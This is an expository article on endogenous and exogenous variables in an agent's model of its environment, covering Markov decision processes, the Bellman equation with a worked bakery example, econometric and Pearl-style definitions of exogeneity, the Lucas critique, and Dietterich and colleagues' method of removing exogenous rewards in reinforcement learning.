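# Endogenous and exogenous variables in an agent's model of its environment

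## State, action, utility and the two kinds of variable

An endogenous variable in a model gets its value from the rest of the model, and an exogenous variable gets its value from outside it. Economists commonly use these terms, as do people in statistics, causal modelling and machine learning. An agent is anything that chooses actions to raise its expected utility, such as a person, a firm or a program. To compare two actions, an agent has to predict what would follow from each. Its model therefore has to separate the variables that its actions can influence, directly or through other variables (endogenous), from those that will take the same course whatever it does (exogenous, and often treated as noise). For example, a farmer can change how wet the soil is by irrigating, but can't change how much it rains.

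Econometricians use "endogeneity" differently. They usually mean that people's choices correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains. This is a problem in drawing conclusions from data, and it can arise whether or not the planner's own actions affect anything.

### States, actions and rewards

Most work on repeated choice starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents it as a loop. At each time step the agent sees the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and sees the new state.

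*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the example of a reservoir. Each day a dam operator decides how much water to release, trying to meet demand without letting the reservoir overflow. The amount released is the action. The state has two parts, the water level and the net inflow from rain, rivers and evaporation. The reward could be minus a penalty for that day's shortages and floods.

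The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain all past information that still affects the future. Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, goes further and holds that a state without this information is not a proper state. For example, if the next electricity price depends on the last three prices, the state must contain all three.

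A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "release five units when the level is above 80, otherwise two". The agent wants a policy with high expected utility, and utility adds up the rewards of all future steps, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes for it. A γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite even if the process never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also favours rewards that come soon. We can interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after the current step. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

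### The Bellman equation

Comparing every possible policy over an endless future, one by one, would be hopeless. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, cuts the problem into single steps:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V(s), the value of state s, is the expected discounted utility of an agent that starts in s and acts as well as possible from then on. R(s, a) is the expected reward for this step. The sum Σ weights the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability, which gives the expected value of the next state. The factor γ discounts that value by one step, and "max" picks the action that makes the whole bracket largest.

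V is well defined even though it appears on both sides. There is one equation for each state, and with finitely many states and γ below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Once the agent has that solution, it only needs to look one step ahead, because V(s′) already accounts for everything that comes later.

The action appears twice inside the bracket. In R(s, a), it changes utility immediately. In Murphy's example, a website chooses which advertisement to show. The choice affects whether this visitor clicks but, in the usual model, not which page the next visitor will be reading. In P(s′ | s, a), the action changes utility through the next state, as when water that the dam operator releases today is unavailable tomorrow.

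An action can also matter through what it teaches the agent. The equation does not show this route because it treats R and P as known. Usually the agent has to estimate them, and some actions are more informative than others. Suppose a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Pulling a lever does not change the machines, but it changes what the gambler believes about them, and so which lever the gambler pulls next. Murphy handles this by making the belief part of the state. The Bellman equation then assigns a value to information as it does to anything else, and it can favour an action that looks second-best today. Powell calls this active learning. Formally, learning is one more way of changing the next state, but the part that changes is the agent's belief. A belief can therefore be endogenous even when what it describes, such as a payout rate, is not.

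### Which parts of the state respond

In the reservoir of Maran and colleagues the level follows a simple rule:

next level = level + inflow − release

The water level is endogenous because the release has some influence on it, even though most of its movement may well come from the weather. The inflow is exogenous because the same rain falls however much water the operator releases.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, state the split for MDPs in general. With e for the endogenous part of the state and z for the exogenous part, it reads:

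P(e′, z′ | e, z, a) = P(z′ | z) · P(e′ | e, z, a)

The factor P(z′ | z) contains neither a nor e, so neither the action nor the endogenous state directly affects the exogenous part. Excluding e also prevents the action from affecting z indirectly. If the inflow depended on the level, a release today would lower the level and so alter the inflow later on. The exogenous part may still influence e. An MDP whose state splits in this way is often called an Exo-MDP. Dietterich and colleagues had in mind a mobile phone network whose operator tunes its settings, while the number of customers and their locations depend on news, special events and traffic accidents.

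Even the reservoir fits the formula only roughly. Evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which changes with the water level if the reservoir has sloping sides. Maran and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but argue that the assumption holds with near-vertical walls and evaporation that is tiny compared with river inflow.

Two other distinctions are easy to mix up with this one. The first is the boundary between agent and environment. By Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so the water level does, although the operator influences it every day. The line between endogenous and exogenous variables runs inside the environment. The other is the distinction between the random and the predictable. A dam operator can know the time of tomorrow's sunset to the minute and still has no influence on it. (Powell's phrase "exogenous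 information" is a trap for the reader here. It covers any news that arrives after a decision, including news that the decision helped to bring about.)

Whether a variable is endogenous or exogenous also depends on how much of the world the model includes. The standard example comes from macroeconomics. The IS model, which describes the market for goods, takes the interest rate as given and determines national income, which falls as the rate rises because higher rates discourage investment. The LM model, which describes the market for money, takes income and the money supply as given and determines the interest rate at which people want to hold exactly the money there is. The interest rate is therefore exogenous in IS and endogenous in LM, and the reverse is true of income. In the combined IS-LM model, both are endogenous and the money supply remains exogenous.

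Treating the interest rate as exogenous can change a model's predictions, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the IS equation is income = 120 − 10 × rate and the LM equation is rate = income/10 − 4. Both hold when income is 80 and the rate is 4. Now the government spends more, and the 120 becomes 140. In IS alone, with the rate still at 4, income rises by 20 to 100. In the combined model, the higher income raises the demand for money, which pushes up the rate and discourages investment. Income settles at 90 and the rate at 5, so income rises by only half as much. IS alone would still give the right answer if a central bank held the rate at 4, so whether the rate counts as exogenous depends on what would happen to it when spending rises.

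In planning problems, too, a single term can make an exogenous variable endogenous. Powell describes the owner of a battery who buys power from the grid and sells it back at a price that depends on its own past values. If the price equation also includes a term proportional to the amount the owner buys, purchases push the price up, and the price becomes endogenous. That term is presumably close to zero for one household battery, but it may not be for a very large one.

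### A bakery with two kinds of demand

A smaller example makes it possible to work everything out by hand. Each morning a bakery orders either 1 loaf or 3 loaves, at a cost of 7 each. It sells them at 10 each and throws away what is left in the evening. Demand on any day is either 1 or 3. The bakery counts the customers it turns away, so it always knows what demand was. The day's profit is the reward:

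| | Demand is 1 | Demand is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Order 3 | −11 | 9 |

Let p be the chance of high demand. Ordering 1 earns 3 for certain. Ordering 3 earns 9p − 11(1 − p) on average, which is 20p − 11. That is more than 3 when p is above 0.7.

In the fixed version of the example, p is 0.8 every day. Ordering 3 earns an average of 5 and ordering 1 earns an average of 3. Nothing carries over from one day to the next, so the best policy is to order 3 every day. Demand is exogenous, as it is in much of operations research. *Modeling uncertainty*, a guide on Powell's website, lists customer demand among the external inputs to a model, along with equipment failures and weather delays.

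In the responsive version customers remember. The chance of high demand is 0.8 if the bakery served everyone yesterday, and 0.4 if it turned someone away. The state now has two values, "served" and "turned away", and today's order helps to decide which of them holds tomorrow. An order of 3 always covers demand, so it always leads to "served". An order of 1 leaves customers without bread whenever demand is high. With γ at 0.9, the Bellman equation for the "served" state compares two numbers:

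- order 3: 5 + 0.9 · V(served)
- order 1: 3 + 0.9 · [0.2 · V(served) + 0.8 · V(turned away)]

In the "turned away" state, p is 0.4 and ordering 3 loses 3 on average, so the comparison becomes:

- order 3: −3 + 0.9 · V(served)
- order 1: 3 + 0.9 · [0.6 · V(served) + 0.4 · V(turned away)]

The solution is V(served) = 50 and V(turned away) = 46.875. In the "served" state, ordering 3 is worth 50 and ordering 1 is worth 45.75. A bakery that starts in that state should therefore order 3 every day. It then never turns anyone away and earns 5 a day on average, as in the fixed version.

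After a day with disappointed customers, the bakery does better to order 1, which is worth 46.875, than 3, which is worth 42. Ordering 3 raises the chance of returning to the "served" state from 60% to 100%, which is worth about 1.1, but it lowers the day's expected profit by 6. The best plan is to order 1 until a quiet day, when a single loaf serves everyone, and then go back to 3.

From a good start, the best policy and the earnings are the same in both versions, but a mistake costs more in the responsive one. In the fixed version, ordering 1 for a day costs 2 and has no later effect. In the responsive version it costs 4.25, which is the same 2 today plus another 2.25 because the bakery will probably face fewer customers tomorrow. A bakery that treats demand as noise leaves out the larger part of that cost, and it can settle on the wrong order permanently.

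Learning also differs between the two versions. In the fixed version, the owner learns the same from either order, because the bakery counts everyone who comes in. Without that count, an order of 1 would sell out every day and the owner would learn nothing about p. In the responsive version, an owner who orders 3 every day never turns anyone away, and so never finds out that the figure is 0.4 after a day when someone is turned away.

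### Structural equations and interventions

Transition probabilities give the chances of what comes next without spelling out which variable acts on which. Structural equations do spell it out. Murphy notes that one can always rewrite a random process as a deterministic function with a random input, and that this is standard practice in control theory and in the study of causality. For the responsive bakery the equations are:

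- p = 0.8 if the bakery served everyone yesterday, otherwise 0.4
- demand = 3 if a random draw between 0 and 1 falls below p, otherwise 1
- order = whatever the bakery's policy gives
- profit = 10 × (the smaller of order and demand) − 7 × order

In each line, the quantities on the right produce the one on the left, and rearranging the terms as in school algebra would lose that meaning. The fixed version differs only in the first line, where p is always 0.8.

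*The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives the general definition, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model consists of exogenous variables with a probability distribution, endogenous variables, and an equation for each endogenous variable. By this definition, the random draw is exogenous in both bakeries. Demand is endogenous in both because it has its own equation, even in the fixed version, where orders can't affect it. Pearl's use of "endogenous" is therefore broader than the one that matters to a planner, who wants to know which variables respond to the action.

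The notation do(x) stands for an intervention, which sets a variable to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. The variable's causes stay as they were, as *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* explains, but its effects may change.

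Setting a variable is different from seeing it take a value. Suppose a hundred bakeries of the responsive kind all follow the best policy, and yesterday fifty of them served everyone and fifty did not. This morning the first fifty order 3 and have an 80% chance of high demand, while the others order 1 and have a 40% chance. Large orders therefore go with high demand in the records, even though baking more does not bring in more customers the same day. The intervention do(order = 3) makes all hundred order 3 but leaves the lines for p and demand unchanged, so the chance of high demand remains 80% for the first fifty and 40% for the others.

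Today's order can affect tomorrow's demand. If a bakery served everyone yesterday, the chance of high demand tomorrow is 0.8 under do(order = 3) and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48 under do(order = 1). In the fixed version, it is 0.8 under either order.

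## What makes a variable exogenous: statistical and causal definitions

Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, remarked that economists know very well what they mean by "exogenous", yet no textbook author had defined it adequately. Three kinds of definition have been the most influential. The first calls a variable exogenous if it is determined outside the model. The second, from the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard, is based on what an analyst can safely ignore when estimating, forecasting or advising on policy. The third is a causal definition that goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo and was developed by Judea Pearl. It compares observed data with what an experiment would produce.

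### Determined outside the model

The Cowles Commission was a research group that shaped econometrics in the 1940s and 1950s. In *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, Cooley and LeRoy (1985) restate its view that because an exogenous variable gets its value from outside the model, a modeller may vary it while holding the other exogenous variables fixed and work out what follows.

In the IS-LM model, for example, we can ask what a larger money supply would do to income, but to ask the same about a higher interest rate, we have to say what raised it. A higher rate comes with higher income if the government spent more, but with lower income if the central bank cut the money supply.

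Which variables a model treats as exogenous is partly a practical choice. Mouchart and Orsi (2016), in *Building a Structural Model*, give the example of a household planning its spending. The usual model takes the household's income as given, although the household also chooses how much to work. They recommend adding an equation for income only when necessary, because it complicates the model. But if the modeller leaves out a necessary equation, the estimates will be wrong and probably unstable.

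An agent can't rely on this definition alone, because leaving a variable's equation out of the model doesn't stop the variable from responding to what the agent does. A very large battery would change the price of electricity even if its owner's model took the price as given.

### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

In their working paper *Exogeneity* (1979), Engle, Hendry and Richard called a variable exogenous "for a given purpose" if an analyst can take its values as given without losing relevant information. They distinguished weak, strong and super exogeneity in a 1983 journal article of the same name.

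All three start from the fact that the joint distribution of two variables splits into two factors:

f(x, y) = f(y | x; λ₁) · f(x; λ₂)

Here λ₁ stands for the parameters that describe how y depends on x, and λ₂ for those that describe how x itself comes about.

**Weak exogeneity** lets the analyst estimate how y depends on x without modeling how x is generated. It holds if the quantities of interest can be computed from λ₁ alone, and if neither λ₁ nor λ₂ restricts the values the other can take.

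Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, illustrates this with the cobweb model of a farm market, in which farmers decide how much to grow by looking at last year's price. With both variables in logarithms, the model is:

- price = b × quantity + error
- quantity = s × last year's price + another error

The two errors are independent, so an analyst who wants b can regress price on quantity and ignore the farmers' behaviour. Now suppose the analyst also assumes that the market's swings shrink after a shock. Each year's swing is b × s times the previous one, so b × s must lie between −1 and 1. If s is 2, b must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The farmers' behaviour, measured by s, now limits the possible values of b, so quantity is no longer weakly exogenous, even though only the analyst's assumptions have changed. Weak exogeneity is therefore about using data efficiently, and we can learn little from it about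 which variables influence which.

**Strong exogeneity** is for forecasting. It requires weak exogeneity and that y does not "Granger-cause" x, meaning that past values of y don't improve a forecast of x based on x's own past. The analyst can then forecast the whole future path of x first and use it to forecast y. If y did help predict x, the analyst would have to forecast the two together, step by step.

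Cooley and LeRoy imagine a central bank that sets the money supply by spinning a roulette wheel. Past income doesn't help predict this money supply, so income does not Granger-cause it. But one variable can help predict another without influencing it. Suppose a dam operator sees accurate weather forecasts and releases water before heavy rain. In records that leave out the forecasts, large releases help predict large inflows, so releases Granger-cause inflow even though they don't affect the rain. Leamer suggested calling Granger causality "precedence" instead.

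**Super exogeneity** lets a policy analyst use the relation between x and y in old data to predict what a new policy for x would do. It requires weak exogeneity and that λ₁ stays the same when someone changes the process that generates x. It always refers to a particular class of changes, since a relation that holds after a small tax cut might fail after a country adopts a new currency.

### The Lucas critique

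The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known reason for wanting such a property. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the large economic models of the day could forecast well and still be useless for comparing policies. The argument has four steps:

1. The equations of such a model describe decisions, such as how much people spend or how much firms invest.
2. The best decision depends on what people expect to happen.
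3. What they expect depends on the policy rule, at least once they understand it.
4. A new rule therefore changes the decisions, and with them the equations that the economist estimated under the old rule.

Lucas's most famous example concerns inflation and output. Each producer sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, it can't tell whether its product has become more valuable or all prices are going up, so it assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Output therefore rises above its trend when inflation is higher than people expected. With made-up numbers:

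output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. An economist who looks at the records will find that the line 0.5 × inflation − 1 fits them well. The economist might advise the government to raise inflation to 6% permanently, which according to the line would keep output 2% above trend. But once people expect 6%, the constant changes from −1 to −3 and the gain disappears. In Lucas's model the slope can change as well. If the general price level becomes more erratic, producers infer less from a rise in their own price and respond less to it.

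The error can be large. Lucas looked at estimates of how much firms invest when the government gives them a tax credit for buying equipment. The estimates assumed that firms expect any credit to be permanent, but governments often used such credits as a temporary boost. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, q is the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and p is the chance that a credit now on will stay on. Lucas took r as 0.14 and δ as 0.15. A credit that firms expect to be permanent has q = 0 and p = 1, which gives 0.29. One that is typically off for five years and then on for one has q = 0.2 and p = 0, which gives 1.31, or about 4.5 times as much. A firm that buys during a temporary credit gets a machine at a discount and can value it at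 full price a year later, so it has good reason to hurry. Lucas thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust, but that the true effect could still be several times the estimate.

The bakery's customers might behave in the same way. In the responsive version, they may stay away after a day when someone left without bread because they expect the bakery to run out again. Suppose the owner announces that the bakery will order 3 every day, and everyone believes it. Customers would no longer have a reason to stay away, and the chance of high demand after such a day might rise from 0.4 to 0.8. An owner who planned from the old records would still order 1 until a quiet day. That plan is worth 46.875, while the announced rule would be worth 50 from the first morning.

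In all of Lucas's examples, the variables on the right-hand side of the equations are exogenous in the sense of coming from outside the model, but the relation still shifts when policy changes. Super exogeneity rules out this shift. In the inflation example, the constant was −1 because it equals −0.5 times average inflation, so a parameter in λ₁ depends on a parameter in λ₂. If people kept expecting 2% inflation whatever the government did, the line would stay the same after the policy change and inflation would be super exogenous. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) applies the three concepts to policy models and to Lucas's critique in particular.

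Lucas showed that relations can shift, but not that any particular one does. Leamer complained in 1985 that there was still no convincing evidence that gaps in people's information mattered much, and that the profession had moved remarkably far in response to an untested theoretical suggestion. Super exogeneity at least makes this an empirical question, since an economist can check whether a relation held when policy changed in the past.

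### Equations as experiments

Haavelmo had approached policy from a different direction in the 1940s. As Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, tells it, Haavelmo's insight was that an economist who writes down an equation has an experiment in mind. Take two equations in which consumption and income affect each other:

- consumption = 0.5 × income + u
- income = 0.5 × consumption + v

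The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects consumption and income. Suppose they are independent and have the same variance. If we regress consumption on income, the slope is 0.8, not 0.5. In a year when people feel like spending (u is high), consumption rises and raises income, so a high income is partly a sign of a high u.

Haavelmo explained the 0.5 by imagining a government that holds income at a chosen level through spending and taxes. This replaces the second equation and leaves the first unchanged, so raising income by 1 raises consumption by 0.5. In Pearl's notation, 0.5 is the slope of consumption under do(income), while 0.8 is the slope we see when nobody intervenes.

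In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth still disagreed about whether such coefficients mean anything. Goldberger read them as the effect of fixing a variable. Wermuth objected that they did not match the regression. Both quoted Haavelmo in support. Pearl thinks both were right, because the coefficients have a causal meaning but no purely statistical one.

A definition of exogeneity follows from this. In an unfinished draft, Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, writes it as:

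P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

A variable x is exogenous for y if setting x to a value gives the same distribution of y as observing x at that value. This holds when x is independent of all unmodelled causes of y. Income is not exogenous for consumption in the example because it depends on u. If consumption had no effect on income, both slopes would be 0.5 and income would be exogenous.

Pearl had already argued in *Causality* (2000) that super exogeneity, properly understood, is the same property. Before writing the book, he asked many econometricians how to tell from a completely specified model whether a variable is super exogenous. Some answered that the concept no longer mattered, and others said it was very important but would take volumes to explain.

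The inflation example suggests that exogeneity in Pearl's sense is not quite the same as super exogeneity. Suppose the central bank surprises everyone with 6% inflation for a single quarter. People still expect 2%, so output rises 2% above trend, as the old line predicts. Setting inflation therefore gives the same result as observing it, and inflation passes Pearl's test. But inflation is not super exogenous for an announced and permanent rise to 6%, because people's expectations change and the line shifts.

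Pearl's answer is that if a policy has side effects, we should ask about the whole policy, do(I), instead of the single change do(x). For example, announcing a policy of higher inflation raises both inflation and the inflation people expect, and a model that includes both correctly predicts no gain in output. This works only if someone has worked out how expectations respond to policy, which is what Lucas found missing.

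### Pearl's objection about notation

Pearl also objects to defining exogeneity through parameters at all. A widely used textbook by William Greene calls x exogenous if the parameters of P(y | x) do not appear in P(x) and are unrelated to those that do. Pearl tests this definition on two binary variables.

The hundred bakeries will do as an example. Let x be 1 if a bakery served everyone yesterday, and y be 1 if demand is high today. Half the bakeries served everyone, so the numbers are:

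| | Demand is low | Demand is high |
|---|---|---|
| Turned someone away | 30 | 20 |
| Served everyone | 10 | 40 |

We can describe the table with four joint probabilities: 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The chance that x is 1 is then 0.1 + 0.4, and the chance of high demand given that x is 1 is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4). These two expressions share parameters, as they would for any two such variables, so no variable could be exogenous under this description. But we can also describe the same bakeries by the chance that x is 1 (0.5) and the chances of high demand in each row (0.4 and 0.8). These parameters don't overlap, and they wouldn't for any other pair of variables, so every variable would be exogenous.

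This objection works against Greene's wording but is weaker against Engle, Hendry and Richard's definition. In Pollock's account of weak exogeneity, the analyst first replaces the original parameters, here the four joint probabilities, with one set for P(y | x) and another for P(x), and only then asks whether the two sets can vary freely. The definition also depends on what the analyst wants to know, which Greene's wording leaves out.

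Pearl's own solution in the draft is similar. He notes that some features of the table depend on P(x) and others don't, whatever symbols we use. The odds of high demand are 4 to 1 after serving everyone and 2 to 3 after turning someone away, so the odds ratio is 6, and it would still be 6 if ninety of the bakeries had served everyone. Pearl proposes to call x exogenous relative to a quantity if that quantity depends only on P(y | x), as this ratio does. This is close to the first condition of weak exogeneity.

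Some of the objection remains, however, because we could also split the table into P(y) and P(x | y), and we could not determine from the data which split will remain valid when someone intervenes. Econometricians knew about this problem before Pearl's book. Leamer pointed out that with two normally distributed variables, we can always write y as a multiple of x plus an independent error, or x as a multiple of y plus an independent error, and asked whether both are then exogenous. He solved this by including the intervention in the definition, so that x is exogenous for y if the distribution of y given x stays the same under a specified family of changes to the process that generates x.

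Pearl wrote in 2010 that no economist had yet objected to his criticism, and that he suspected this reflected confusion more than agreement. Mouchart and Orsi later in effect replied. They agree that for a statistician a choice of parameters only labels distributions, but they argue that a structural model needs parameters that describe a real economic mechanism and remain stable when circumstances change. If a monopolist sets the price and customers decide how much to buy, splitting the joint distribution into a distribution of price and a distribution of quantity given price describes how the market works. The opposite split fits the data equally well but doesn't describe how the monopolist or the customers behave. In a competitive market, price and quantity are determined together, so neither split would describe the mechanism.

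That reply concedes Pearl's main point, since the joint distribution does not show who sets the price. Hendry seems to have disagreed, at least in 1998, when he told Pearl that the joint density is the basis and structural equations are merely an interpretation of it. Hendry is right that any model has to fit the joint density, but Pearl's argument is stronger for an agent choosing between actions, because the agent needs to know which interpretation is true.

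### Unaffected by the action, or uncorrelated with the error term

In regression, a variable is exogenous if it is uncorrelated with the error term, which stands for the causes of the outcome that the equation leaves out. *Endogeneity and Simultaneity*, a chapter on the history of econometrics, uses the word in this sense. Meeting this definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a variable to be unaffected by the agent.

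Suppose that in the fixed version of the bakery, the 0.8 chance of high demand is an average over two kinds of days. Half of all days are festival days, when demand is always high, and on the others the chance is 0.6. The owner doesn't follow the festival calendar but can see that a nearby hotel raises its prices for festivals. The bakery's orders have no effect on the hotel. But in a regression of demand on the hotel's price, the error term includes the festival, which is strongly correlated with the price.

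This would mislead anyone who wanted to know how changing hotel prices would affect bread sales, but the owner only wants to know how much to order. Ordering 3 earns 9 when the hotel is expensive but only 1 on average when it is cheap, so on cheap days the owner does better to order 1 and earn 3. Using the hotel's price this way raises the bakery's average daily earnings from 5 to 6. The price is useful here because it is correlated with the error term.

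The cobweb market is the opposite case. This year's quantity is uncorrelated with the error in this year's price equation, because the factors that affect the harvest are unrelated to those that later affect buyers. But the quantity responds to last year's price. Suppose s is 0.5 and b is −0.8, and a government agency buys grain and pushes up this year's price by 10%. Farmers will grow about 5% more next year, which will lower next year's price by about 4%. An agency that took the harvest as given because it passed the regression test would predict neither change.

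Econometricians call such a variable "predetermined" and reserve "strictly exogenous" for one that is uncorrelated with the errors of all periods, including past ones. An agent can still control a strictly exogenous variable. If a farmer tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to irrigate, the farmer fully controls the amount of irrigation, yet it is uncorrelated with everything else that affects the crop.

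For planning, then, it matters whether the agent's actions affect a variable, which is the distinction an Exo-MDP makes. Correlation with the error term matters when the agent wants to estimate the strength of an effect from records. The grain agency needs b to predict how much a larger harvest will lower the price, and a regression gives the right b only because the quantity is uncorrelated with the error.

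## Planning when the noise does not depend on actions

A commuter can choose a route but can't control the traffic, an example Dietterich and colleagues used to present their 2018 work on exogenous variables. Suppose a self-driving car learns its route by trial and error, and Tuesday's trip takes ten minutes longer than Monday's. Tuesday's route may be worse, or the traffic may have been heavier. The car will need many trips to average out the effect of traffic. It could learn from far fewer if it could subtract the delay it would have had on any route.

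Problems of this kind can be modeled as an Exo-MDP, whose transition probabilities are the product of P(z′ | z) for the exogenous part of the state (the traffic) and P(e′ | e, z, a) for the endogenous part (the car's position). The split makes the model much smaller. Take a reservoir with ten possible water levels, ten possible inflows and five possible releases. Without the split, a transition table needs 50,000 entries, because it covers 500 state-action pairs and 100 next states. With the split, it needs 100 entries for the inflow and 5,000 for the level. Because P(z′ | z) does not depend on the action, the operator can also forecast the inflow once and use that forecast to compare any number of release plans.

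### Splitting the reward

The main theorem of Dietterich and colleagues concerns the reward. Suppose it is the sum of two terms:

R(e, z, a) = R_exo(z) + R_end(e, z, a)

The first term depends only on exogenous variables. The second can depend on anything, including z. According to the theorem, the value function then splits in the same way. With h steps left to go:

- V(e, z; h) = V_exo(z; h) + V_end(e, z; h)
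- V_exo(z; h) = R_exo(z) + γ · Σ P(z′ | z) · V_exo(z′; h − 1)
- V_end(e, z; h) = max over a of [ R_end(e, z, a) + γ · Σ P(z′ | z) · P(e′ | e, z, a) · V_end(e′, z′; h − 1) ]

The equation for V_exo has no "max" in it, so V_exo is just the expected value of the rewards that arrive whatever the agent does. The equation for V_end is an ordinary Bellman equation with those rewards left out. Any policy that is optimal for this smaller problem is also optimal for the original one.

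The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent maximises R_exo(z) + R_end(e, z, a). The first term is the same for every action, so we can take it out of the maximum. Suppose the split holds with h − 1 steps left. With h steps left, the agent maximises the sum of four terms: R_exo(z), R_end(e, z, a), the discounted expectation of V_exo(z′; h − 1) and the discounted expectation of V_end(e′, z′; h − 1). We can take R_exo(z) out of the maximum as before, and also the V_exo term, because P(z′ | z) does not depend on a. These two terms sum to V_exo(z; h), and the maximum of the sum of the other two is V_end(e, z; h).

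For example, suppose the bakery buys insurance that pays 20 on every day of low demand. In the fixed version, where the chance of high demand is always 0.8, this adds an average of 4 a day. Ordering 3 now earns 9 on average and ordering 1 earns 7. The difference is still 2, so the owner can ignore the insurance when deciding how much to order.

In the responsive version, where customers stay away after a day when someone left without bread, the owner can't ignore the insurance. Ordering 3 every day now brings in exactly 9 a day, which is worth 90 at a discount factor of 0.9. But ordering 1 every day, starting from the "served" state, is worth about 112, because it keeps customers away and the insurer pays for the quiet days. An owner who left the insurance out of the calculation would order 3, which is the worse policy. The proof fails here because the orders affect demand, so the expected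 insurance payments depend on the action and can't be taken outside the maximum.

Any reward satisfies the assumption that the reward is a sum, because R_end can depend on z. We can always set R_exo to zero and put the whole reward in R_end. The theorem still holds in that case, but it is useless. Its usefulness depends on how much of the reward's variation we can move into R_exo.

### When a smaller reward is easier to learn from

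This theorem is of little use to an agent that already knows the transition probabilities and rewards, but it may help a lot when the agent has to learn from experience, because the exogenous reward adds noise to its data.

Suppose an agent wants to estimate what a policy earns on average by running it N times and averaging the totals. A standard result, Chebyshev's inequality, tells it how many runs are enough. To be within ε of the truth except with probability δ, it is enough that

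N ≥ Var(total) / (δ · ε²)

The total is the sum of an exogenous and an endogenous part, so its variance is Var(exo) + Var(end) + 2 · Cov(exo, end). If the agent removes the exogenous part, only Var(end) is left. Removing it therefore lowers the required number of runs exactly when

Var(exo) > −2 · Cov(exo, end)

This always holds if the two parts are uncorrelated or move together, provided the exogenous part varies at all. It can fail if they move in opposite directions, because then the exogenous reward cancels some of the variation in the endogenous reward.

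Both cases are easy to produce in the fixed version of the bakery. An owner who orders 3 makes a profit of 9 with probability 0.8 and −11 with probability 0.2, which has a variance of 64. By the formula, the owner needs 1,280 days to estimate the average to within 1 with 95% probability. Suppose the owner also has a car park that brings in 30 on days of high demand. Total income is then 39 or −11, its variance is 400, and the same precision takes 8,000 days. (Chebyshev's inequality is crude and a real owner could manage with fewer days, but the ratio would still be about six to one.) The owner does better to keep the car park out of the bakery's accounts.

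The opposite happens with the insurance. An owner who orders 3 receives 9 on busy days and −11 + 20 = 9 on quiet ones. Because the total never varies, one day is enough to learn the average, and removing the insurance raises the number of days needed back to 1,280. The condition fails because the variance of the insurance payments, 64, is less than minus twice their covariance with profit, 128.

But the condition also depends on the policy. An owner who orders 1 makes a profit of 3 every day, and the insurance only adds noise to that. Dietterich and colleagues derive equations, similar to the Bellman equation, that give the variance and covariance for any policy and starting state. But these equations require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have at the start. The analysis also covers only evaluating a fixed policy. They argue that finding a good policy is hard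 for closely related reasons, which seems right, but they leave that to experiments.

### The 2018 experiments

The experiments used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much each action is worth in each state. One learner trained on the full reward. Others first collected data, used one of two algorithms to estimate which part of the state was exogenous, and fitted a regression that predicted the reward from that part. They then trained on the part of the reward that the regression didn't predict.

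The most realistic test used five days of hourly data from a mobile phone network with 105 cells. The action was a signal power threshold that determined when a phone could switch to another frequency band, and the reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. Dietterich and colleagues could not experiment on real customers, so they built a simulator by stitching together pieces of the recorded data. The learners that removed the exogenous reward converged after 165 steps. By then, the learner with the full reward had achieved 73% of their improvement over the manufacturer's recommended settings. It needed another 90 steps, or 54% more, to match them.

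A second problem, with one exogenous and one endogenous variable, was designed to break the covariance condition. The exogenous reward peaked when the exogenous variable was at −3, and the endogenous reward peaked when the endogenous variable was at 3. When the exogenous variable rose or fell, it pushed the endogenous one the same way, so when one reward was high the other tended to be low. The variance of the exogenous return (0.235) was less than minus twice the covariance (0.388), so the theory predicted that removing the exogenous reward would slow learning.

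It did for a learner that received the true split from the experimenters. But the learners that estimated the split kept up with the one that used the full reward. This surprised Dietterich and colleagues, who concluded that the algorithms had found exogenous state that nobody had noticed. They counted the result as partial support for the theory.

The third problem had 30 variables, 15 of them exogenous, and the learners observed only mixtures of all 30. All the learners trained on the full reward for the first 1,000 steps, during which the endogenous reward fell. After that, the learners that removed their estimate of the exogenous reward did much better than the one that didn't. One of them also outperformed the learner that used the true split.

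In the second and third problems, no learner came close to the best policy by the end, so these two experiments measured how fast the learners improved early on. The phone network is better evidence of a practical gain, though it is a single simulated network.

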